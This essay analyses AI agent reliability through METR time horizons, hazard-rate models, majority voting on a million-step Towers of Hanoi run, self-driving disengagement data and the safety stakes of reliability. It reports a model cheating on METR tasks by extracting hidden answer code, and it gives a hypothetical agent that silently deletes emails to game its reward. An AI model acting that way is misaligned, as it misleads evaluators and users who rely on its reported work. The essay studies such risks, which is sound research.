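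The models also became less accurate as a run went on, possibly because the text they had to read grew longer or because it contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these two causes by rewriting the record of earlier turns. When they corrected every past answer, very large models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The larger the share of wrong answers they inserted, the lower the accuracy at that turn. A language model learns to continue a text in the way the text has been going, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely, and making the models bigger didn't eliminate this effect.

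Training Qwen3 models to reason before answering kept earlier mistakes from lowering their accuracy, which was the same at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues then measured the longest list of words that leading reasoning models could add up at once and get right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

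By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per word and Gemini's to about 99.8%. That difference would hardly show up on an ordinary test, but it let GPT-5 complete a task eighteen times as long. However, a model can add a long list in separate groups, so the 2,176 words needn't form a chain in which each step depends on the last. Sinha and colleagues also warn that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, since real agents have to choose among many possible actions.

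In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) studied a task in which the agent does have to act. The agent follows a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time, and each link reveals only the next. Qwen2.5-72B always reached the end of chains with two or four links, and it succeeded 87% of the time with eight. If its accuracy per link had stayed constant, it would have succeeded 76% of the time with sixteen links, but it succeeded only 13% of the time.

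Mittal compared the simple formula with alternatives across nine models and four kinds of task, and it described the decline best in 28 of 36 cases. But within long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. Most of these models were small or already old in 2026, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models, but they do suggest that the formula can be too optimistic for a model that can't recover from its own mistakes.

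### Measuring length in human time

Most work doesn't divide into equal, countable steps, so METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a particular type of program, took seconds. One of the eight-hour tasks was to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. METR paid professionals to attempt most of the tasks and used the times of those who succeeded.

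It then had each AI agent try every task about eight times and fitted an S-shaped curve showing how the success rate fell as tasks got longer. The task length at which the curve passes 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. This horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days (seven months), and possibly faster from 2024.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much sooner. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new results, the times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace an employee for two hours. In one comparison by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a program as its maintainers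 did.

METR also requires a long task to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. In a real multi-hour task, such as debugging a complicated system, each repair may expose a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Sinha and colleagues' list of words is a much less connected task.

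Agents have far shorter horizons when they have to succeed more often. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, although both doubled at about the same rate. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) relays METR figures for GPT-5 of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Someone who read only the first figure might give GPT-5 a two-hour task that it would fail about half the time.

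### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The new values mostly fell within the old margins of error, so the measurement seems reasonably stable for models of moderate ability. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

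The main difficulty is probably a shortage of long tasks. The longest in the original collection took about 30 hours, and most were far shorter. If a model solves the majority of even the longest tasks, its success rate never falls to 50% within the data. Its horizon then has to be extrapolated from the fitted curve, and a few lucky or unlucky results can move the estimate by many hours. New tasks of this length are expensive to make because METR has to pay several experts to spend days on each one.

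Cheating makes a model's horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored such attempts. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

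The commentator Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that these horizons describe ordinary work. He points to OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI, in which the length of task completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. He attributes this to real work being messier than tasks a computer can grade. Kwa and colleagues had also found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, although performance on those tasks had improved at a similar rate. Data from one company over four months aren't enough to show whether the trend has slowed outside METR's tests, but they are a good reason not to equate a 16-hour horizon with two days of an employee's work.

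### Whether the risk of failure stays constant

METR doesn't publish horizons at 99% success. It would need many more tasks to do so, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. A model with a true success rate of 99% has more than a one-in-three chance of completing 100 attempts without failing, so 100 attempts aren't enough to reliably distinguish it from a perfect model. Anyone estimating how long a highly reliable agent could work has to extrapolate, and the result depends on how the risk of failure changes during a task.

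The simplest possibility is that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Radioactive atoms behave this way. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the pⁿ formula with minutes of human time in place of steps.

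Under a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 is about a half. The best model in METR's data at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough to a third, given how noisy the data were. But a quarter was at the end of Kwa and colleagues' range closest to a third, and GPT-5's 80% horizon is less than a fifth of its 50% horizon.

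People didn't fit Ord's model either. They completed about half of METR's 1.5-hour tasks, so at a constant hazard rate they should have completed about 6% of the 12-hour ones, but they completed more than 20%. Ord thought people might be better at repairing their earlier mistakes, or that the figures might mix skilled people with less skilled ones.

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting another researcher's reanalysis of METR's data using a curve called the Weibull distribution. The chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the overall length and k sets how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task continues, so an agent that has survived the beginning is less likely to fail later. Estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37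 for people. More capable models had lower hazards throughout but about the same k.

For a given 50% horizon, a falling hazard means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones than a constant hazard would, because more of the failures happen near the start. The next table applies the different assumptions to an agent with GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its last column shows the time until a later model could do tasks of that length with 99% success, if all horizons kept doubling every seven months.

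| Assumption | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Wait for 99% success at 2 h 17 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 44 minutes | 2 minutes | 3.6 years |
| METR's S-shaped curve | 25 minutes | 29 seconds | 4.7 years |
| Declining hazard, k = 0.6 | 21 minutes | 7 seconds | 5.9 years |

The time horizons these assumptions imply differ by about a factor of two at 80% success and by a factor of 17 at 99%. Ord reports an even larger gap at 99%, where the Weibull curve gives a horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does. Both curves fit the data about equally well, because nearly all the data lie in the middle, where the curves agree. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain".

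The disagreement is smaller in terms of dates, at a little over two years. If steady doubling continues, it quickly makes up for a bad starting point.

### What repeated runs can add

The apparent fall in the hazard could also come from mixing easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of hard work and a 10% chance in each hour of easy work. If it starts 100 hard runs and 100 easy ones, 30% of them fail in the first hour. At the start of the fifth hour, about 6 hard runs and 66 easy ones remain, and 13% of those fail during that hour. The average hazard has fallen by more than half because most of the hard runs have already failed, even though the hazard for each kind of work has stayed the same.

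A horizon curve that seems to show a falling hazard could equally come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or even a rising one, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that it undermines the later conclusion that the hazard falls. Measuring the same curve more accurately wouldn't show which explanation is right.

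Zhao's solution is to look at how often an agent succeeds twice at the same task:

1. Find how often two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed. Say it is 40%.
2. Find the length at which single runs succeed 40% of the time.
3. If that length is two hours, the hazard is constant, since doing one hour twice is as risky as doing two hours once.
4. If it is more than two hours, the hazard falls during a task. If it is less, the hazard rises.

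The comparison works even when some tasks are harder than others, because a hard task is hard on both runs. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's published runs. For five leading models, including o3 and GPT-5, the older set of results suggested a rising hazard. In the newer set, nine of ten leading models seemed to have a rising hazard when Zhao used all the tasks, but none clearly did when he used only tasks that METR had timed with real people.

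These results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that repeated runs are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Zhao also has to assume that a two-hour task resembles the first two hours of a longer one. If tasks get harder for an AI faster than they get longer for a person, the method would show a rising hazard even when nothing gets worse during a run. A better experiment would run agents on the same task cut to several lengths, which is roughly what Sinha and colleagues and Mittal did with artificial tasks. They found that accuracy fell during a run, but Sinha and colleagues also found that reasoning models avoid one of the causes.

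For someone deciding what to hand over to an agent, the mixture of tasks may matter more than the shape of the hazard. According to METR's page, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 99% horizons in the table are averages over all such tasks. On the third that GPT-5 always solved, it may already be quite reliable for two hours or more. But METR normally uses six runs per task, and a model that succeeds 90% of the time would succeed on all six about half the time. A company that could tell in advance which tasks were in that third could safely delegate far longer work than the table suggests.

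### Whether fewer mistakes amount to greater ability

Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too, but for some of them reliability and ability are nearly the same thing. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers by hand takes 10,000 single-digit multiplications, as well as a lot of adding. Someone who gets each multiplication right 99.9% of the time will almost never get through all of them without an error. At 99.99% they will succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.999% about 90%. They can now do something they couldn't do before, without having learned any new mathematics. The same could be true of an agent that checks thousands of files for a security flaw or works through every case in a long proof.

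Removing the last errors might also require a kind of understanding that is useful for other tasks. Most requests to a shop's customer service agent concern late parcels, refunds and forgotten passwords, and an AI agent that handles only these might be right 99% of the time. The rest are unusual, such as one from a widow who wants to close her late husband's account while a parcel is still on its way. If each unusual situation comes up once in a million requests, the agent has to handle 9,000 different ones to get from 99% to 99.9%. Nobody could write a rule for each, so the agent would probably need to work out what people want, what the company can do and what would follow from each choice, which begins to look like general understanding.

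This argument is plausible, but an agent can often avoid mistakes without understanding more. It can pass anything unusual to a person, just as a self-driving car can slow down and stop. It only has to recognise that a case is strange, which is much easier than resolving it. Many errors are plain slips, such as a miscopied number, that a simple check would catch. Understanding every odd request a shop receives also takes far less ability than understanding physics or running a government. The argument is strongest where nobody is available to take over the difficult cases.

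A more basic problem is that the formula assumes the agent can do every step. If it can't do one of a task's 100 steps, it fails the task every time, and raising its reliability on the other 99 from 99% to 99.999% doesn't help. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by supplying the plan and all the knowledge required, but in most valuable work, finding the plan is a large part of the job.

GPT-5's results suggest that many of its failures came from missing abilities. If slips alone had decided its success on two-hour tasks, with the same 50% odds for every task, six runs of a task would all have ended the same way only 3% of the time. In fact, about two thirds of the tasks had uniform results. If OpenAI had removed every slip from GPT-5 but taught it nothing new, it would have solved the third of tasks with mixed results every time, and its overall success rate would have risen from about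 a half to two thirds. Greater reliability might also have let it solve some of the tasks it always failed, since a model that nearly always slips at one difficult step looks the same as one that can't do that step. But a consistent failure is more likely to reflect a missing skill or a repeated misunderstanding than bad luck.

The growth in METR's horizons reflects both kinds of progress. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later reasoning model. GPT-4 failed 12 times because it kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1 did this only twice. Faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic caused 6 of GPT-4's failures and 7 of o1's, but o1 was failing at harder tasks. Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes, as well as better logical reasoning and tool use. They don't estimate how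 much each contributed, so we can't use the seven-month doubling time to predict how much reliability alone would lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

Higher reliability is therefore weak evidence of progress towards superintelligence, which needs abilities that careful repetition can't supply. The reliability route doesn't need those abilities, because an agent that could take only familiar steps would satisfy the route's third premise if it could keep taking them for a month with nobody checking.

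## What extra reliability costs

The reliability route's second premise is that spending more money can add nines of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%. Hern assumed that it can, with the price rising tenfold for each nine, but he made up the prices. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, thinks that every nine takes about as much work as the one before. When a model can answer a question several times and the final answer is chosen by vote, each nine takes a roughly constant number of extra votes.

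### The same work for every nine

In October 2025, Karpathy described the "march of nines" to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first nine. He said each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes as much work as the last, because daily use keeps producing situations that nobody prepared the product for. He guessed from memory that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years.

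The next table compares his pattern with Hern's illustration, assuming that going from 99% to 99.9% reliability costs $1 billion in both. An added step is one more step that an agent can take before its chance of having failed reaches 50%.

| Improvement | Hern: price | Hern: price per added step | Karpathy: price | Karpathy: price per added step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% to 99.9% | $1 billion | $1.6 million | $1 billion | $1.6 million |
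| 99.9% to 99.99% | $10 billion | $1.6 million | $1 billion | $160,000 |
| 99.99% to 99.999% | $100 billion | $1.6 million | $1 billion | $16,000 |

If Karpathy's pattern holds, each extra nine of reliability still makes it ten times more expensive to avoid one more error in single answers, so most buyers would eventually stop paying for more. For long tasks, each extra nine cuts the cost of adding another step to a tenth of what it was, so a company that sells month-long work would have good reason to keep improving reliability.

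Even if each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work to achieve, checking that the errors are gone takes more work each time. To be 95% sure that a system fails less than once in 1,000 tries, a tester needs about 3,000 tries in a row without a failure, and for once in 100,000 tries, about 300,000. The number of tests needed therefore rises tenfold with each nine, as in Hern's illustration. This is a serious obstacle if each test is a drive across a city, but a minor one if a computer can run and grade each test in a second.

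### How voting removes errors

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model picks the right one with probability p, independently on each try. A program keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead. We can find the chance that the wrong answer wins by pairing up sequences of votes:

1. Take any sequence that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it must contain w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1−p)^w.
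2. Reverse every vote. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead, and its probability is (1−p)^(w+k) × p^w.
3. Divide the first probability by the second. Everything cancels except (p/(1−p))^k, whatever w is.
4. Every sequence in which the right answer wins has exactly one such partner, so the right answer is (p/(1−p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one.
5. One of them wins sooner or later, so the wrong answer wins with probability 1/(1 + (p/(1−p))^k).

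The formula comes from an old problem about gamblers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses it to work out how many votes a long task needs. The table applies it to two models, one that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time.

| Lead required | Wrong results at 90% | Average votes at 90% | Wrong results at 60% | Average votes at 60% |
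|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 40% | 1 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 31% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 3.7 | 23% | 8.1 |
| 4 | 0.015% | 5.0 | 16% | 13.4 |
| 5 | 0.0017% | 6.2 | 12% | 19.2 |

If a model is right 90% of the time, raising the required lead by one vote cuts errors about ninefold and takes 1.25 more votes on average. Each extra nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold cut in errors, therefore takes about 1.3 more votes, no matter how reliable the result already is. For a model that is right 99% of the time, raising the lead by one vote cuts errors 99-fold, adding almost two nines for about one more vote. For a model that is right 60% of the time, each extra nine eventually takes about 28 more votes. Voting doesn't help a model that is right half the time, and it makes results worse for a model that is usually wrong. A model that is wrong 60% of the time by itself is wrong 77% of the time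 after a vote with a required lead of three.

Hern and Karpathy had in mind the cost of developing a better system, whereas votes are a running cost. A developer pays once for a better model that benefits every user, but extra votes add to the cost of every question. If an answer costs a tenth of a cent, one more vote on each of a trillion questions costs $1 billion. Voting is therefore good value for a bank with a million important decisions to make, but may not be for a free chatbot.

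### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson and most of the other researchers work at the AI laboratory of Cognizant, a technology services company. They tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed. Three disks take 7 moves, ten take 1,023, and twenty take 1,048,575.

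In an earlier study at Apple, leading reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes up to 63 moves. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the models failed completely with more than about eight disks.

Meyerson and colleagues used twenty disks and a separate model call for each move. Each call gave the model the rules, the previous move, the current position and a simple procedure. The procedure was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The model had to reply with the next move and the resulting position, and the program passed both to the next call.

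They first measured how often several models made mistakes on a sample of moves, then chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly cheap model that doesn't reason at length before answering. They calculated that a lead of three votes was enough for a 95% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without an error. The program requested three answers for each move at once, and more if those differed. It discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such answers often came from a model that had become confused.

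The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. GPT-4.1 mini got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong when its answers were short. At that rate, a single pass without voting would almost certainly have gone wrong within the first 5,000 moves. Requiring a lead of two votes would have left about one expected error in the whole puzzle. With a lead of three, the chance of a wrong move is, by the formula, about one in a billion, or one in a thousand for the entire run.

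*Ingest*, an online summary of the experiment, puts the cost at about $3,500, or a third of a cent per move, though this may be a projection rather than the final bill. Since nearly every move took three votes, a single pass would have cost about $1,200. Tripling the cost was enough to reach six nines of reliability, whereas in Hern's illustration the sixth nine alone would cost 100,000 times as much as the first.

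A longer puzzle would need only slightly more votes per move, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves. Even a model that got one move in ten wrong could have finished the twenty-disk puzzle with a lead of eight votes, which would take about ten votes per move, if its errors were independent.

### Why the puzzle suited voting

An ordinary computer program of a few lines solves the Towers of Hanoi perfectly and costs almost nothing to run. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and use the puzzle to test whether a language model can follow a procedure they supply for a very long time. The model did not have to find a plan, and Cognizant describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan".

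The steps were also tiny, which kept the cost down. Suppose a model gets 99% of steps right and each voter completes 100 steps before the program compares the answers. According to the cost formula, each step then costs nearly three times as much as it would with voting on every step. With 1,000 steps per voter, it costs about 23,000 times as much, because almost every voter makes a mistake somewhere in the batch and its answer then rarely matches another voter's.

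Few real jobs divide so neatly. The position of the disks is all a model needs to choose the next move, but a lawyer drafting a contract has to remember what the client said last week and why the other side objected. Votes are also hard to count in such work because good contracts, unlike correct moves, are never identical. A person or program has to judge whether two contracts amount to the same answer, and that judge makes mistakes too.

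The errors in the puzzle were mostly independent. When the model ran through a set of 10,000 random moves twice, it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, though, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would explain. Meyerson and colleagues found that discarding long and badly formatted answers helped mainly by removing many of these shared errors.

Move 10,241 took 18 votes. The program listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but the model sometimes read one list backwards. It then tried to put disk 13 on disk 14, which was at the bottom of its peg. The wrong answers described the resulting position in two different ways, which split their votes, and the right answer eventually won. If the model had made this mistake more than half the time, and always in the same way, the wrong move would probably have won the vote and ruined the run.

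Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test models that divide up the work themselves. In a small experiment, GPT-4.1 mini split multiplication problems into simpler parts and voted on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. The model did slightly more than follow somebody else's plan, but people worked out how to split up multiplication long ago, and the answers are still easy to compare.

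### What this means for cheap models

Voting favours cheap models, because a buyer can make up for a slightly higher error rate with one or two more votes. Meyerson and colleagues recommend choosing the model with the lowest ratio of price to accuracy. By this measure, a model that costs a tenth as much and is right 99% of the time beats one that is always right. Among the closed models they compared, GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest projected cost. The more expensive reasoning models would have cost more than GPT-4.1 mini even if they had never made an error.

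gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters, had the lowest projected cost and is small enough to run on a good laptop. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini, which runs in OpenAI's data centres, only because OpenAI's service was more dependable than the one that offered the open model. So a small model can probably be extremely reliable at routine steps.

This both weakens and supports the case for the reliability route. If buyers can get reliable routine work from cheap models and a voting program, they don't need to finance frontier research. But such systems could work unsupervised for a long time, as the route's third premise requires, and many more people could afford them. Voting helps the accumulation route less, because it only makes a model do consistently what it already does right more often than not.

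### Reliability in more ordinary work

Agents that browse the web or deal with customers give a better idea of how reliability has changed in messier work. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. They first released the study in February and later extended it to newer models. It divides reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures between them:

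- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with failed tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is whether its confidence matches its results, so that people can tell when it is likely to be wrong.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, such as by changing a booking without permission, and how much harm this does.

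Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps, and τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

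Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. It then faced five rewordings of the instructions, tools that had a 20% chance of failing, and data in unfamiliar formats. After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence.

Accuracy rose a great deal over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Even the newest models often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on the next. They usually handled tool failures, but could fail a task because a customer said "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task.

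New models can make fewer mistakes than old ones despite these results, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. They measure an agent's consistency on a task by taking its success rate over the five runs, doubling it, subtracting 1 and squaring the result. Five successes and five failures both score 1, while four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. If an old model always fails a task and a new one succeeds four times out of five, the score falls from 1 to 0.36, although any customer would prefer the new model.

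The lag between accuracy and reliability therefore depends partly on how they are defined. Two years of spending greatly increased the share of right answers, which is Hern's measure. It did less to improve the reliability a company needs before it stops checking an agent's work. An agent that fails on 10% of tasks can be very useful to someone who reviews its work, but unusable to someone who can't.

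Reliability could also rise from 99% to 99.9% if agents were better at predicting their own errors. Suppose an agent gets 10,000 of a million requests wrong, and 9,000 of those errors are in the 5% of requests it is least sure about. If people check only that 5%, at $1 per request, they can remove the 9,000 errors for $50,000, compared with $1 million to check everything. Newer models are better at judging how often they are right overall, but this method requires them to tell their successes from their failures. They have improved at that on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse than older ones.

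Voting works best on errors that vary between attempts, so inconsistent results are less discouraging than they look. If a model is right four times out of five, sampling it until one answer leads by three votes would give a wrong answer only 1.5% of the time, assuming its errors are independent and its answers can be compared. An agent would have to vote before acting, though, because it can't repeat an action such as issuing a refund to see which attempt was right.

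### The record of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the longest-running test of what it takes to make AI more reliable in the open world. Karpathy told Dwarkesh Patel that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a self-driving truck in 1986, and that Waymo, Google's sister company, gave him a perfect drive around Palo Alto in about 2014. He thought then that the technology was nearly ready, but in 2025 he still considered it far from finished, because few such cars were on the road and they cost more than they earned.

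He also suspected that people were doing more of the work than passengers realised. Companies employ staff in remote centres to help cars in difficulty, so he thought they had partly moved the driver out of sight. He admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system. If he is right, some of the last nines of reliability came from human labour, which is a running cost, like voting.

Companies that test self-driving cars on California's public roads report their mileage and disengagements, which are occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) analysed these reports for four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. The last column of the table extends each company's trend until its disengagement rate has fallen tenfold.

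| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Time per nine at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | 9 years |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | 2.7 years |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | 1.3 years |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | no improvement |

Cruise and Pony AI improved at roughly the pace that Karpathy remembered from Tesla. Waymo had the best record, with one disengagement about every 12,000 miles, but its improvement was too slight for Pan and colleagues to distinguish from none. This could mean that each nine is harder to add than the one before, as Hern assumes in the illustration. Or Waymo may have moved to more difficult roads as its cars got better, which would hide their progress.

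Two years of data aren't enough to tell which pattern is right, especially as the analysis assumes that each company's rate changes by the same percentage every month. Disengagements are also different from crashes, and a car can do something dangerous without anyone taking over. The figures end in 2019, so they don't show how safe Waymo's cars are now. They also leave out spending, so they can only support a claim about how many years each extra nine of reliability takes, not how much money.

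Dwarkesh Patel doubted that AI agents would take as long to become reliable as self-driving cars. Much of the early work on self-driving went into teaching computers to recognise objects and make sense of unusual scenes, and today's models already have much of that ability before anyone adapts them to a job. Karpathy replied that it wasn't clear how much of that ability they really have at that stage, and that software engineering covers far more kinds of situation than driving does. An agent can also do years of human work, and make the errors that go with it, in much less time. But programmers can test software on a computer before anyone uses it, which is much cheaper than testing a car on the road.

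### Errors that more votes don't remove

Spending more works best against errors that happen on one try but not the next. When answers are easy to compare, having the system answer several times and taking a vote removes these errors cheaply. Spending also reduces errors in rare situations, but more slowly, because someone has to notice each kind of situation and prepare the system for it, which is the work Karpathy described.

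Voting can't remove errors that every copy of a model makes. Suppose a model gets 1% of questions wrong. Nine tenths of these errors are occasional slips, and the rest are on questions it gets wrong every time. Voting can reduce the error rate to 0.1%, which adds one nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%), but a million more votes wouldn't reduce it any further. Pan and colleagues cite recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so an engineer can't multiply their error rates to find the chance that all of them fail.

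Some shared errors become independent if the voters differ more. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question for each voter or using several different models. Rewording might work fairly well, because Rabanser and colleagues found that models are sensitive to wording, so a model may get a question wrong in one form and right in another. Different companies' models may still share mistakes learned from similar training data. If a request is ambiguous, every model can only guess at its meaning, and the remedy is to ask the customer what they meant.

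Further training can correct an error that all the copies share once somebody has found it, but voting makes such errors harder to find. Disagreement between copies is a useful warning, but there is none when they all make the same mistake. Voting also wouldn't remove a consistent tendency to pursue something the developers didn't want, because every copy would share it.

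## Whether a more reliable system is safer or more dangerous

An AI agent can be reliable at doing what people want, or at achieving whatever goal it is pursuing. These are the same only if its goal is what people want. The last premise of the reliability route is that systems acting alone for long stretches can pose an existential risk. Leaving aside people who deliberately use AI to do harm, this premise holds only if agents' reliability at achieving their goals improves faster than their reliability at doing what people want.

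### Right and wrong aims

Suppose someone asks an agent to deal with their email, and they want a good answer to every message that needs one. The developer trained the agent by rewarding it whenever no unanswered messages were left, which it could achieve by deleting messages as well as by answering them. The agent may have learned either to write good answers or to empty the inbox.

| What the agent pursues | Often slips | Rarely slips |
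|---|---|---|
| Good answers | Answers most messages well, but sometimes sends one to the wrong person | Answers every message properly |
| An empty inbox | Deletes awkward messages clumsily, so the owner soon notices | Deletes awkward messages without a trace, so the owner sees an empty inbox and trusts it |

Fewer mistakes are better if the agent has the right aim, but if it has the wrong one, its mistakes protect the owner by revealing what it is doing. A reliable agent with the wrong aim looks the same from outside as a reliable agent with the right one, at least until somebody complains that they never got a reply. An agent doesn't need feelings or desires to have an aim in this sense, only behaviour that consistently leads to the same kind of result.

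The formula for long tasks shows how much difference slips can make. In the next table, an agent attempts a million tasks of 500 steps each, any slip ruins the task, and the agent pursues something harmful in one of every 1,000 tasks.

| Accuracy per step | Useful tasks finished | Harmful tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6,600 | 7 |
| 99.9% | 606,000 | 606 |
| 99.99% | 950,000 | 951 |

Two extra nines of accuracy make the agent about 145 times as likely to finish a task, whether the task is useful or harmful. To keep the number of harmful tasks finished at 7, the developer must cut the share of tasks with a wrong aim from one in 1,000 to about one in 145,000. If developers can do that, extra reliability makes the agent safer, since it also prevents accidents caused by slips. The reliability route depends on developers failing to do so, or at least falling behind.

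### How models' errors divide

Whether AI systems fail mostly through slips or through wrong aims is partly an empirical question. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues tried to answer it by dividing models' errors into bias and variance. They did the research in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic.

Suppose a bathroom scale gives a 70-kilogram person readings that average 72 kilograms, and single readings typically differ from that average by 4 kilograms. The constant 2-kilogram error is bias, and the scatter is variance. Statisticians square both, so the average squared error is 2² + 4² = 20, and the scatter accounts for 16 of that, or 80%. Hägele and colleagues call this share "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0%, when a model makes exactly the same mistakes every time, to 100%, when its mistakes are pure scatter.

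To measure how much of a model's error came from bias and how much from variance, the researchers generally asked it each question at least 30 times. A model that always chose the same wrong answer had only bias, while one that chose a different wrong answer each time had a lot of variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included science and general-knowledge exams, fixing software, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. For the software tasks, they recorded which automated tests the repaired program passed on each attempt.

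Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how much reasoning the models wrote. For every model and task, errors were more scattered on questions where the models wrote more, meaning that variance made up a larger share of them. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty alone might have caused this. To check, the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much more scattered.

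The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. As model size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and slightly more scattered on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface step by step. Making these models larger reduced bias much faster than variance. The models seemed to learn which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

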